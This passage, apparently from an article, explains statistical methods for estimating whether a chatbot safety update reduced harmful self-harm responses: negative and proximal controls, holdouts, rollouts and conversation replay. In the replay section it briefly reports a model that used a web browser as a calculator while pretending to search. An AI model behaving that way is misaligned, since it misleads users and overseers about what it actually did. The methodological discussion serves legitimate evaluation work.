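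But groups tend to differ less than individual users do, so each group needs a lot of data. Suppose the high-risk share varies between countries with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each country would need about 3,000 conversations to bring the variance from chance below 5% of the variance from real differences. If harmful responses occurred at a rate of 5 per 100,000 conversations, a country with a million conversations would have about 50, and chance alone would typically move that count by about seven.

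Larger groups also don't help if more than one hidden difference matters. Two countries can have the same untreated harm rate even though one has a few users in severe distress and the other has many in mild distress. If severely and mildly distressed users are active at different hours, W will differ between the countries, and a shift in traffic from one to the other will violate screening-off.

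### Measuring how the control depends on risk

Another option is to find out directly how W relates to the hidden confounder. Vollmer and colleagues assume that the analyst knows this relation, so the outcome does not have to reveal the confounder. In one test on a laboratory device that measures light, they ran a separate experiment with the confounder set to zero to estimate the noise in their control.

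A chatbot company could have clinicians assess a sample of users as high-risk or low-risk. In the two-type example, they would find that W occurs in 50% of high-risk conversations and 10% of low-risk ones. The high-risk share of all traffic is then

(30 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 50% before, and (20 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 25% after.

The analyst also needs the harm rate for each type. Let h be the share of all before-period conversations that are harmful and high-risk, and l the share that are harmful and low-risk. The logs show that 20% of conversations are harmful and that 9.2% are harmful and also have W, so

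h + l = 0.20

0.5 × h + 0.1 × l = 0.092

The solution is h = 0.18 and l = 0.02. Dividing each by 0.5, its type's share of traffic, gives harm rates of 36% and 4%. With a quarter of after-period traffic high-risk, the untreated harm rate is 12%, as it should be.

This estimate is fairly robust to errors in the clinicians' assessments. If they put the rate of W among high-risk conversations at 55% instead of 50%, the estimated untreated harm rate would be 13.6%. But the method assumes that the rate of W within each type is the same in both periods, and that W is unrelated to harm within each type. It also assumes that two types are enough to describe the hidden differences between users.

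### Checking the screening-off assumption

An analyst can't test screening-off directly. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in testing whether a control has its own effect on the outcome. An analyst can still check screening-off partially in several ways.

Checking for impossible estimates would miss many serious errors. In the two-type example, the formula gives a possible answer whenever W in the after period is between 26% and 46%, which happens when the high-risk share is between 40% and 90%.

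A more direct check uses two earlier periods with no safety change between them. Tchetgen Tchetgen pointed out that when a treatment has no effect, the recorded outcome is the untreated outcome for everyone, so the analyst can check whether W differs between the two periods among conversations with the same outcome. If the high-risk share fell from 50% to 45% between two such periods, the rate of W among harmless conversations would fall from 26% to 24.1%. With 10,000 independent conversations per period, that drop is almost three standard errors. Even if the check is passed, screening-off may fail when the safety change launches, since a launch may bring in different users.

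#### Disagreement between controls

Park and colleagues suggest repeating the estimate with different controls. If one control is known to be valid and adding another changes the estimate by more than chance can explain, the added control is probably invalid.

Agreement between controls is much weaker evidence. In the two-type example, all controls that depend only on the user's type give the same wrong answer, however many the analyst uses. If a second control occurs in 60% of high-risk conversations and 20% of low-risk ones, its rate is 56% among harmful conversations, 36% among harmless ones and 30% in the after period. The formula again gives −30%.

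A different kind of control would expose the problem. Suppose the user's first message mentions a specific plan for self-harm in 40% of conversations that would be harmful and 10% of those that would be harmless, whatever the user's type. The rate in the after period would be 13.6%, and the formula would correctly give 12%. Because the two estimates disagree, the analyst would know that at least one control was invalid, but not which estimate to believe. Controls that relate to harm in different ways are therefore more useful for this check than several measures of the same hidden trait.

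#### Allowing for a violation

An analyst can also calculate how the estimate would change if screening-off failed by a given amount. In the appendix to the 2014 paper, Tchetgen Tchetgen does this with a parameter, ρ, that measures how strongly W is related to the part of treatment assignment that Y0 does not explain. Screening-off corresponds to ρ = 0, and the analyst repeats the estimate for a range of other values.

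Tchetgen Tchetgen's version is for outcomes on a scale, but a simpler one works for yes-or-no harm. Let d be the average difference in W between the after and before periods, in percentage points, among conversations with the same untreated outcome. Subtracting d from W in the after period gives

**untreated harm rate after = (mean W after − d − mean W before among harmless) / gap in W**

In the two-type example, d is −8.4 points, and using that value changes the result from −30% to the correct 12%. The analyst would not know the right value of d, but could see how much the result depends on it. The next table shows this for the invented case where the formula worked. In that case, the gap in W is 30 points, W is 13% in the after period, and the company observes a harm rate of 9%.

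| Assumed d | Untreated harm in the after period | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| −3 points | 20% | −11 points |
| −1 point | 13.3% | −4.3 points |
| 0 (screening-off holds) | 10% | −1 point |
| +0.3 points | 9% | 0 |
| +1 point | 6.7% | +2.3 points |

A violation of 0.3 points would eliminate the estimated benefit. That is about the standard error of W with 10,000 conversations, so the company could not claim from this analysis that its safety change worked.

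Park and colleagues ran a similar analysis for Zika. They let the 2013 birth rate help predict which state a municipality was in, even after accounting for the birth rate it would have had in 2016 without Zika. The estimated fall in births was no longer statistically significant once they assumed that each extra birth per 1,000 people in 2013 roughly doubled the odds that a municipality was in Pernambuco. They considered a violation this large unlikely, but the birth rates alone can't confirm that, and the two states are at opposite ends of Brazil and could differ in many lasting ways.

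A chatbot company may be able to base its range for d on evidence. It can measure how much W usually changes between earlier periods among conversations with the same outcome, then check whether its conclusion still holds under a change that large.

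## Using two controls, bounds and sensitivity analysis

In the two-type example, the single-control formula gave an untreated harm rate of −30% because a harm flag doesn't reveal whether a user is high-risk. Proximal causal inference can solve this problem by using a second control alongside the negative control outcome W. The second control is a negative control exposure Z, which carries information about the hidden confounder U but has no effect of its own on harm or on W. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2017) proved that two such controls can be enough to identify a treatment's effect, even if the analyst never observes the confounder or learns how the controls depend on it.

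The tutorial *Demystifying Proximal Causal Inference* (Ringlein, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from vaccine safety. People who readily see a doctor may differ from others in which vaccines they get and how often they report side effects. Researchers used visits for ringworm as Z and visits for injuries after vaccination as W. Ringworm shouldn't cause the side effects and the vaccine shouldn't cause injuries, but both kinds of visit reflect how readily someone seeks care.

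### Solving the two-type example

Suppose half of the chatbot's before-period conversations come from people who signed up through an app store and half from people who signed up on the website. The sign-up channel is Z.

| Sign-up channel | High-risk share (hidden) | Harm rate before | Rate of W before |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | 80% | 29.6% | 42% |
| Website | 20% | 10.4% | 18% |

Harm differs by 19.2 points between the two channels, and W differs by 24 points. If the only relevant difference between the channels is their mix of users, harm moves 19.2 / 24 = 0.8 points for every point that W moves. The analyst can estimate this multiplier here, whereas equal-bias corrections have to assume it. W fell by 10 points between the periods, so untreated harm fell by 8 points, from 20% to the correct 12%.

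The general method uses a bridge function, b, which must reproduce the average harm in every channel before the safety change:

E[b(W) | Z = z, A = 0] = E[Y | Z = z, A = 0] for every z.

With two channels, this gives two equations:

0.42 × b(1) + 0.58 × b(0) = 0.296

0.18 × b(1) + 0.82 × b(0) = 0.104

The solution is b(1) = 0.76 and b(0) = −0.04. W occurs in 20% of conversations in the after period, so the untreated harm rate is 0.20 × 0.76 − 0.80 × 0.04, or 12%.

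This bridge also averages 36% among high-risk conversations and 4% among low-risk ones, which are the true harm rates. Each channel mixes the same two types in different proportions, so a function of W that gives the right average in both channels must give the right average for each type, and therefore for any new mix of the two.

The estimate is also fairly precise. With 10,000 independent conversations per period, the 95% interval for the effect runs from a fall of about 4.3 points to a fall of about 1.7 points. This precision depends heavily on how much the channels differ. If their high-risk shares were 52% and 48%, the interval for the untreated harm rate would extend roughly 12 points either side of the estimate.

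### What the two controls have to satisfy

| Assumption | Formal statement | Meaning in usage logs |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden type explains the confounding | Y0 is independent of A, given U and X | Without the safety change, each type would have the same harm rate in both periods |
| W depends only on the type | W is independent of A and Z, given U and X | Within each type, W is equally common in both periods and both channels |
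| Z has no separate link to harm | Z is independent of Y0, given U, A and X | Within each type, the before-period harm rate is the same in both channels |
| Overlap | Every type in the after period also occurs in the before period | The old logs contain every type of user |
| Completeness | Variation in U shows in the controls | The channels have different mixes of types, and W differs between types |

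This approach requires W to depend only on the type, instead of requiring screening-off. When high-risk users leave, W can become rarer among harmless conversations without causing any error, as long as the rate of W within each type stays the same.

The method still requires stability over time. Suppose exams lead low-risk users to chat later at night, so that W occurs in 14% of their after-period conversations instead of 10%. The overall rate of W is then 23%, and the method gives an untreated harm rate of 14.4% instead of 12%. Comparing channels in the old logs could not reveal this error, because the change in behavior happens after those logs were recorded.

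However, such errors shift the two-control estimate much less than the single-control estimate. In this example, an unrelated movement of 1 point in W shifts the two-control estimate by 0.8 points and the single-control estimate by 5 points. The difference is even greater for rare harms. If harm occurs in 180 per 100,000 high-risk conversations and 20 per 100,000 low-risk ones, the same movement in W shifts the two-control estimate by only 4 per 100,000. With a single control, the shift is always at least 1,000 per 100,000.

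### Finding a second control in usage logs

Sign-up channel is a doubtful choice for Z if product defaults differ between channels. Suppose website accounts start with a stricter filter that halves harm, so their before-period harm rate is 5.2% instead of 10.4% and the multiplier rises to about 1.02. Suppose also that the high-risk share halves in both channels, while each channel still provides half of the traffic. Using this method, the company estimates an untreated harm rate of 7.2%, but the true rate is 10.2%. If the safety change prevents a quarter of the harm, the company observes 7.65% and wrongly concludes that the change slightly increased harm.

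A company knows its own defaults, so it can look for channels that share them. It can also run the old model with each channel's settings on the same stored messages and compare the harm rates. If some direct effect remains, the analyst can assume a range of sizes for it and see how the estimate changes. *A regression-based approach for bidirectional proximal causal inference* (2025) formalizes this analysis, with one parameter for each control's direct effect.

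Z could also come from users' earlier behaviour, such as whether someone mentioned insomnia in a previous month. That measure would pair poorly with a W based on conversations after midnight, because people with insomnia are awake at night whatever their risk of harm. In a better pair, Z and W would reflect distress in ways unrelated to each other.

The timing of the launch can also invalidate W. Ringlein and colleagues warn against using a measurement as W if it influenced who got the treatment. A similar problem arises if a company releases a safety change because severe first messages have just spiked. If part of the spike was chance, W will fall after the launch even if the mix of users stays the same.

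Analysts can check that Z and W are associated within each period, as they should be if both reflect the hidden type. A strong association does not prove that the controls are valid, though, because insomnia would also produce one.

### How many hidden types there are

Completeness requires the controls to distinguish at least as many states as the confounder has, and nobody knows how many it has. Ringlein and colleagues give the example of education, where the relevant difference might be whether someone finished school, which degree they hold or how many years they studied.

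In the chatbot example, the high-risk group might contain two types of conversation. Suppose a third come from people in crisis, with a harm rate of 68%, and the rest come from distressed people, with a harm rate of 20%, so the group's average is still 36%. If half of each type start after midnight and the two types appear in the same proportions in both channels, the old logs look the same as they would with a single high-risk type.

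Now suppose that everyone in crisis leaves, while high-risk users still make up a quarter of the after-period traffic. Without the safety change, the harm rate would be 8%, but the two-control estimate is still 12%. If the change prevents a quarter of the harm, the company observes a rate of 6% and reports a 50% reduction instead of the true 25%.

More detailed controls can help, but not reliably. In simulated data, *ProximalFM* (2026) found only a weak correlation, 0.166, between the number of variables in a control and how much it revealed about the hidden causes on average. Completeness fails if the controls miss even one hidden cause. *Assumption-Lean Post-Integrated Inference with Surrogate Control Outcomes* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025) describes how this could happen in genetics, where many control genes might respond in the same way to two different cell states. Similarly, ten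 measures of late-night use may reveal no more than one measure does about who is in crisis.

Defining the confounder more narrowly doesn't avoid the problem. Ringlein and colleagues imagine two researchers who compare antidepressants using one yes-or-no control of each kind, and who learn that treatment resistance and recurrent depression both affect the controls, the choice of drug and the outcome. One researcher counts only treatment resistance as the confounder, so the independence assumptions fail. The other counts both conditions, which makes independence plausible, but yes-or-no controls can't distinguish the four combinations of the two conditions. Ringlein and colleagues favour the broader definition because it points to a remedy, finding more controls.

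Miao and colleagues show that an analyst can sometimes test whether there is any effect even when Z has too few categories to estimate it. W must still have as many levels as there are hidden types, and the combinations of period and channel must outnumber the levels of W. If the safety change had no effect, a single bridge should fit every combination.

In the two-type example, suppose the high-risk share falls to 40% in the app-store channel and 10% in the website channel. The old bridge predicts harm rates of 16.8% and 7.2%, but the company observes 12.6% and 5.4%. With enough data, the test would reject the hypothesis that only the mix of users had changed. It would not show that the safety change caused the difference, because a new grader that missed a quarter of the harm would produce the same figures.

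### When the correction makes things worse

*Bias Formulas for Violations of Proximal Identification Assumptions* (Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) calculates the bias in linear models where the confounding is more complex than the controls can capture. In one case, an extra hidden cause affects both controls but neither the treatment nor the outcome.

Night work could play this role if night workers tend to sign up through one channel. In the next table, night work raises the rate of W in one channel by the same amount in both periods. Each channel still provides half the traffic, and the loss of high-risk users lowers W by 10 points. The true untreated harm rate is 12%, but the uncorrected comparison uses 20%.

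| Effect of night work on W | Gap in W between channels | Multiplier | Estimated untreated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 points | 0.80 | 12% |
| Adds 8 points in the app-store channel | 32 points | 0.60 | 14% |
| Adds 14 points in the website channel | 10 points | 1.92 | 0.8% |

The method corrects too little when night work widens the gap, but the result is still better than the uncorrected comparison. When night work narrows the gap, the method corrects far too much, and the error grows from 8 points to 11.2.

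Cobzaru and colleagues prove a similar result for their linear models. The two-control estimate is always less biased than an unadjusted one if the extra cause links the two controls in the same direction as the confounder does, but it can be far more biased if the directions are opposite. They tentatively recommend choosing controls that are positively associated with each other. But an analyst can observe only the overall association, which can be positive even when one hidden cause links the controls negatively. In the last row of the table, W is more common in the app-store channel, yet the correction makes the estimate worse.

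In another of their cases, a second confounder affects the treatment and the outcome but neither control. The method removes the bias from the first confounder and leaves the bias from the second. This can be worse than no correction if the two biases were partly cancelling out. Suppose the loss of high-risk users lowers the untreated harm rate from 20% by 8 points, while a dangerous online craze raises it by 6, so the true untreated rate is 18%. The uncorrected comparison uses 20% and is off by 2 points, while the two-control method gives 12% and is off by 6.

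An analyst with many candidate controls may not need all of them to be valid. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) selects valid controls automatically in linear models, and according to Ringlein and colleagues, it works when up to half the controls of each kind are invalid. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* requires the analyst to know that at least a certain share of the candidates for Z are valid. A company could lack a firm basis for setting that share, even if it knows its product well.

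### Estimating a missing placebo rate in an HIV trial

*Proximal Learning for Trials With External Controls* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem much like the one in usage logs. The HPTN 083 trial compared two drugs for preventing HIV, injected cabotegravir and a daily pill. It had no placebo group, so it could not show directly how many infections either drug prevented. The paper therefore uses the placebo group from AMP, an antibody trial with similar entry criteria. AMP's placebo group corresponds to the before-period logs, and HPTN 083 corresponds to the after-period traffic.

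The main hidden confounder was the risk of HIV transmission where each participant lived. W was whether a participant had rectal gonorrhoea or chlamydia at the start of the trial. Among those with a test result, about 15% in HPTN 083 and 12% in the AMP placebo group had one of these infections. Z was whether the participant lived in Latin America. The researchers learned the bridge from AMP and averaged it over the values of W in HPTN 083. This version of the method needs Z only in the data used to learn the bridge, so a company would need sign-up channels only for the period before the safety change.

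| | HIV infections within a year |
|---|---|
| HPTN 083, cabotegravir (observed) | 0.41% |
| HPTN 083, daily pill (observed) | 1.22% |
| HPTN 083, placebo, ordinary adjustment (estimated) | 2.9% to 3.0% |
| HPTN 083, placebo, two controls (estimated) | 4.3% to 5.5% |

The correction raises the estimated reduction in infections from about 86% to 91–93% for cabotegravir, and from about 58% to 72–78% for the pill.

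The conclusion that cabotegravir works is more secure than the estimated placebo rate. The supplementary results with other choices of W and other recorded characteristics imply placebo rates from about 2.4% to 7.2%, with no known true rate to check them against. Region could also affect infections directly, for instance if preventive drugs were easier to get in some countries, which would make it equivalent to a product default. In the AMP placebo group, these drugs were detectable for 39% of follow-up time, so "placebo" here doesn't mean no protection.

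Song and colleagues also developed a method for rare outcomes that works with a continuous confounder even though both controls are yes-or-no. It replaces completeness with assumptions about the mathematical form of the relations between the confounder, W and the infection rate. The method may suit rare harms in usage logs, but an analyst would have to defend those assumptions without observing the confounder.

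### Reporting a range

The bridge method in the HIV study assumes that classifying local risk as high or low is enough. Song and colleagues provide a bound for when it isn't. Let Γ be the largest factor by which knowing someone's exact risk, and not just whether it is high or low, could change the odds of their being in one trial instead of the other. The true placebo rate then lies in this range:

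**estimate / Γ² ≤ true untreated rate ≤ estimate × Γ²**

The paper doesn't apply the bound to its trial estimates, but the calculation is simple. If we start from 5.5% and ignore chance, the range reaches the pill's 1.22% only when Γ is about 2.1, and cabotegravir's 0.41% only when Γ is about 3.7. The chatbot result is much more fragile. With an estimated untreated rate of 12% and an observed rate of 9%, the range includes no effect once Γ reaches about 1.16.

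When completeness isn't credible, an analyst can also use partial identification to find every value of the effect consistent with the data and the remaining assumptions. Ringlein and colleagues note that informative bounds may be possible with incomplete or invalid controls, or even with only one kind of control.

The example with people in crisis shows how assumptions affect the range. Suppose human reviewers establish that high-risk conversations make up a quarter of after-period traffic, and that untreated harm rates are 68% for people in crisis, 20% for distressed people and 4% for everyone else. Nobody knows what share of the high-risk conversations involve people in crisis. If it could be anything from none to all, the overall untreated harm rate is between 8% and 20%. With an observed rate of 9%, the effect could be anything from a 1-point rise to an 11-point fall.

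If reviews of earlier months suggest that people in crisis always make up between 20% and 40% of the high-risk group, the untreated rate is between 10.4% and 12.8%. The effect is then a fall of between 1.4 and 3.8 points. This range supports the claim that harm fell, but the claim depends on the share of people in crisis in the high-risk group. Sampling error would widen the range.

### Using weekly data

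A company with many weeks of data on its harm rate can use synthetic control methods. These predict what a treated group's harm rate would have been without the change, using a weighted combination of series from untreated groups, such as products that still use the old model. Analysts often choose the weights by regressing the treated group's earlier outcomes on the untreated series. This regression can underestimate a hidden shift if the untreated series have noise of their own.

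Chan Park and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen's single proxy synthetic control addresses this problem. It applies their single-control method to time series, with the untreated series as the controls.

Suppose a control series equals the weekly untreated harm rate plus unrelated noise, and the harm rate and the noise each have a variance of 4. Regressing harm on the control gives a slope of 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5. If the control's average falls by 4 points after the launch, the regression predicts that untreated harm fell by only 2. The single proxy method instead divides the variance of harm by its covariance with the control, which gives a slope of 4 / 4, or 1, and the correct fall of 4 points.

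The method doesn't need a long period of data after the launch, which is useful for a chatbot that may get another update within a month or two. Park and Tchetgen Tchetgen use conformal inference, which checks whether the gaps between actual and predicted harm after the launch are unusual compared with those in earlier weeks.

But chance variation in harm biases the slope, as it does the single-control formula. If chance adds a variance of 4 to the weekly harm rate, the slope becomes 8 / 4, or 2, and the predicted fall is 8 points instead of 4. For rare harms, a company would need very large samples or longer intervals to reduce this variation. Alternatively, it could use a second control series as Z and divide Z's covariance with harm by Z's covariance with W. This removes the bias, provided the chance variation in harm is unrelated to Z.

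## Designs that need fewer assumptions

The corrections so far use logs in which every conversation after the change received the new version. A company can drop many of the assumptions behind these corrections if it keeps the old version running for some users or can find out how the old version would have answered.

### Randomised holdouts

In a randomised holdout, a company launches the safety change to most users and temporarily leaves a small random group on the old version. Both groups use the system in the same weeks, and the same grader scores both. A school holiday or a surge of new users affects the two groups equally, apart from chance, so the harm rate in the holdout directly estimates what the rate among the other users would have been without the change.

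Rare harms need large holdouts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₀ to p₁ with an ordinary 5% significance test, a company needs about

n = 7.84 × (p₀ + p₁) / (p₀ − p₁)²

independent responses in each group. The table starts from 5 unsafe self-harm responses per 100,000, the rate that Williams and colleagues recorded for GPT-5.2. The last row uses their rate for GPT-5.4.

| Rate with the safety change, per 100,000 | Responses needed in each group | Extra unsafe responses in the holdout |
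|---|---|---|
| 1.75 (a 65% fall) | 500,000 | 16 |
| 2.5 (a 50% fall) | 940,000 | 24 |
| 3.7 (a 26% fall) | 4.0 million | 52 |

Williams and colleagues' largest sample from one model had about 700,000 conversations. A company can shrink the holdout by grading many more responses from the new version, but it would still need at least 630,000 from the old version to detect a 50% fall. It also has to assign users, rather than single responses, to each version, since one person's conversations affect one another. If every affected user received four unsafe responses, the company would need about four times as many responses as the table shows.

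Randomisation does not stop distressed users from leaving, so the company should also count harm per person among everyone it originally assigned.

A short holdout may also miss slow effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Experiments on these platforms typically last three days to three months. Most participants thought effects seldom change sign after that, but changes to content quality were one of the exceptions.

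Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe such a case at Facebook, where a random group of users had feeds with fewer protections against low-quality material such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Users might similarly leave a stricter chatbot at first and return later, which would change who appears in its logs.

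If the company keeps updating the main version during a longer holdout, the comparison measures the combined effect of all the updates, not just the safety change. *SQR* (2018), a paper on expanding online experiments in stages, observes that most long-term holdouts end without anyone learning anything, and advises companies to run one only to answer a clear question.

A negative control outcome is still useful here. If W differed between the groups before the launch by more than chance can explain, either the assignment went wrong or the logs recorded the groups differently. If the severity of users' first messages starts to differ only some weeks after the launch, the safety change has probably altered who returns or what they write. That difference is an effect of the change, so the analyst shouldn't subtract it as bias.

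### Whether to withhold a safety improvement

The holdout in the second row of the table would expose people to about 24 unsafe responses about self-harm that the new version would have avoided. Those people did not agree to this, and the knowledge gained mostly benefits others. A person who gets dangerous advice during a suicidal crisis may suffer harm that the company can't undo.

The argument for a holdout is that companies can be wrong about what works. At the rates in that row, an effective safety change prevents 2,500 unsafe responses in every 100 million. A company that mistakes a fall in its logs for a real improvement may stop looking for a change that would prevent them. Many launches are also gradual for technical reasons, and if some users must wait anyway, choosing them at random does not make more users wait.

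Meta has published rules for holdouts of this kind. It delays enforcement on a small share of rule-breaking content for up to seven days to measure what enforcement achieves. It does not delay action on severe violations such as images of child exploitation.

A similar limit seems reasonable for chatbots. A short holdout is easiest to defend when the company doesn't know whether a change helps and the harm is moderate. It is much harder to defend when tests on identical conversations already show a large improvement in responses about suicide, because the company would be withholding the update mainly to measure the improvement more precisely.

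A company that runs a holdout should make it large enough to show whether the safety change reduced harm. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards*, argue that researchers owe this to participants, since field experiments affect them directly. They recommend calculating in advance the size of effect the trial could detect, and publicly registering the outcomes and analysis before collecting data.

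### Staged rollouts

In a staged rollout, the safety change reaches some regions or accounts before others. The groups still waiting show how harm changes over the same weeks without it. An event that moves harm by the same number of points in every group cancels out of the comparison. Difference-in-differences therefore assumes parallel trends, meaning that harm would have moved by the same number of points in every group without the safety change.

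The order of the rollout matters because companies rarely choose it at random. A company might start with the region where harm has just spiked, and the estimated effect of the safety change would then include any fall in harm that was going to happen anyway.

Choosing the order at random fixes this, but a few regions give weak evidence however many conversations each one contains. With six regions, there are 20 ways to choose the three that go first. Even if the safety change does nothing, those three have a 1 in 20 chance of showing the three largest falls in harm. With eight regions and four going first, the chance is 1 in 70.

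Spillover happens when a change affects people who have not received it. Suppose untreated harm would be 12% in two regions, and a new filter lowers it to 9% in the first. Some of the blocked users then open accounts registered in the second region, where harm rises to 13%. Comparing the regions gives an effect of 4 points, although the filter lowered harm in the first region by only 3. The extra point is harm that moved to the second region, wrongly counted as a benefit. Wilder and Zhou recommend randomising whole groups, such as hospitals or schools, when researchers can't confine a system to individuals. For a chatbot, randomising by country would cause less spillover than randomising by account.

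Here a negative control can show whether the mix of users changed differently in the two groups. If conversations after midnight become rarer by the same amount in both regions, the shift probably cancels out. If they become rarer only in the region with the filter, the analyst needs to apply one of the corrections described earlier or find out whether the filter drove those users away.

### Interrupted time series

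When the launch reaches everyone at once, the analyst can extrapolate the earlier trend and compare it with what happened, a design economists call an interrupted time series. Suppose the weekly harm rate was 20%, 19%, 18% and 17% before the launch, then 13% in each of the next four weeks. The average fell by 5.5 points, from 18.5% to 13%. But if the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have averaged 14.5% in those four weeks, so the estimated effect is a fall of only 1.5 points. Wilder and Zhou illustrate a worse case, in which outcomes improve after a launch but by less than the earlier trend predicted, so the system appears to have done damage.

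The method handles steady drift, but extrapolation is imprecise. If weekly rates vary independently around a straight line, an estimate from four weeks of data on each side of the change has a standard error about 2.7 times as large as that of a simple before-and-after comparison. Chatbot companies often have little more data than this. For example, the sample Williams and colleagues took from GPT-5.1 covers four weeks.

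The rates also vary a lot from week to week. Across harm categories, the typical variation within one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues caution that the company was also updating the models' instructions during these periods. A trend that reflects several earlier interventions is a poor guide to what would have happened without the latest one.

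Wilder and Zhou ask anyone who reports a before-and-after comparison to publish at least the earlier trend and any changes in the population's composition. The report can also include a negative control outcome, W. If W departs from its own trend in the week of the launch, something besides the safety change probably happened.

### Two causes in the same week

Extrapolation fails when another event coincides with the launch. Suppose a company releases a safer model on the same day that it adds a crisis hotline link to the chat window. The trend predicts a harm rate of 12%, the logs show 9%, and the share of conversations after midnight is exactly as predicted. Let δ be the effect of the new model on harm in percentage points and η the effect of the link. The logs show only that

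δ + η = −3.

The model may have lowered harm by 3 points while the link had no effect, or the link may have lowered it by 3 points while the model had no effect. The model may also have raised harm by 2 points while the link lowered it by 5. All three possibilities produce the same harm rate in every week after the launch.

The control can't distinguish the two causes because neither affects it. Collecting more conversations only measures the −3 more precisely. Completeness doesn't help either, because the hidden mix of users has not changed. A control would help only if the second event affected it. For example, if a news story brought in many new users, measures of who is writing might show their arrival.

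To separate the two causes, the company needs some conversations that received one without the other. It could have launched the link a few weeks later, or shown it to a random half of users. If one change went live a few hours before the other, hourly data might separate their effects, but at a few cases per 100,000 the counts would usually be too small.

#### Comparing users of the same version

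*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) proposes a way to remove the effects of events that influence all users equally. A new model usually improves more at some tasks than at others, so users see different improvements depending on what they use it for. The analyst multiplies the model's quality score for each task by that task's share of a user's earlier activity, then adds up the results. In Tribbia's simulated data, the latest model scores 4.41 on coding and 3.77 on creative writing. A user whose earlier activity was 80% coding and 20% creative writing gets an average quality of 4.28, while a user with the reverse split gets 3.90.

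The method compares such users while they are all on the same version. Press coverage and marketing that reach both groups equally can't explain the difference between them. The method uses task shares from before the launch, because people may move towards tasks that the new model does well.

Tribbia tested this on simulated records of 100,000 users over 26 weeks. The method recovered 81% to 88% of the true effect on the number of days users were active, compared with 63% for a version that ignored which model was in use. Correcting for noise in the task shares brought the estimate to 102%. But the same correction made the estimate for the risk of users leaving worse, raising it from 136% to 158% of the true effect. Nobody has yet shown how the method performs on real logs, where its assumptions might fail.

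A company could adapt this method to study harm by comparing people who often discuss mental health with people who seldom do. But a news story about suicide would affect the first group much more than the second, and the method would count that difference as an effect of the update. The method also assumes that harm in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the update. A negative control measured in both groups could reveal some violations of this assumption.

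### Replaying stored conversations

A company can test the old and new models on the same conversations instead of comparing two groups of users. It takes a stored conversation up to one of the user's messages, has each model write the next reply, and scores both replies with one grader. The mix of users can't differ between the models because the messages are identical. The grading rules are also the same, although the grader may still make different errors on each model's replies.

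What the company learns depends on which conversations it replays. In the earlier example of high-risk and low-risk users, replaying before-period conversations through the new model would show harm falling from 20% to 15%, which is the effect on that traffic. Replaying after-period conversations through the old model would give the missing 12%, the harm rate without the change. This requires the old model to still be available, and it works best with users' first messages, since later ones may respond to something the new model said.

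#### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company now uses replay in safety reviews before launches. The company's forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, with some errors roughly ten times larger. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

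The results for unsafe self-harm responses show why both models should go through the replay:

| Unsafe self-harm responses per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Production logs | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Both rows show a fall, but an analyst who compared GPT-5.4's replayed rate of 5.5 with GPT-5.2's logged rate of 5.0 would have predicted a rise. For the previous launch, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the replay showed a fall from 7.3 to 1.3, while the logged rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0. These rates are based on few cases, so chance may explain much of the disagreement.

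Replay can go wrong because the test environment differs from the live product. Williams and colleagues checked this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 and comparing the result with its logged rate. The model had not changed, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the replay itself. This negative control for the method showed that such differences accounted for most of the largest errors. In one case, replay predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, but the actual rate was 35.2.

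They also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from both its own period and GPT-5.2's, in the same test environment. This isolates the effect of a change in traffic, which analysts can't observe in ordinary logs. The largest difference in any category was a factor of about 2.5. A shift of that size could make harm appear to fall by 60% with no change in the model. But some of the measured difference may be due to chance, and the conversations also contained earlier replies by different models.

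Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the logged rate of banned content changed by at least half, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. But across all 20 categories, it predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. Both comparisons use the logged rate as the benchmark, and that rate also reflects changes in traffic, so a perfect estimate of the model's effect could still score badly.

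Outsiders can run a weaker version of the test with public data. OpenAI had five of its models answer about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.

#### What users would have done next

A replay produces only one new reply, so it can't show whether the user would then have ended the conversation, argued or come back the next day. It can also understate the benefit of a safer model. If the old model told a distressed user something cruel and the user's next message was desperate, the replay gives the new model that desperate message, which its own earlier reply might have prevented.

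In December 2025, Anthropic described a related test that gives its newer models real conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles that earlier models had handled, to see whether the newer models can recover once a conversation has gone wrong. The conversations come from people who pressed a feedback button, so they may not represent ordinary traffic. In separate multi-turn test scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. Such scenarios cover more of a conversation, but nobody knows how closely a scripted or simulated user resembles a person in crisis.

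A negative control based on users' messages can't differ between the models in a replay, because both receive the same messages. Such a control is more useful for judging whether the replay's result still applies. If first messages have become much more severe since the company stored the conversations, the company should replay newer ones.

### Logging replies that users did not see

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) offers a way to study users' reactions without a planned experiment. A chatbot can give different replies to the same message because it chooses its words partly at random. The company saves one reply that the chatbot could have given but didn't, along with its probability relative to the reply shown.

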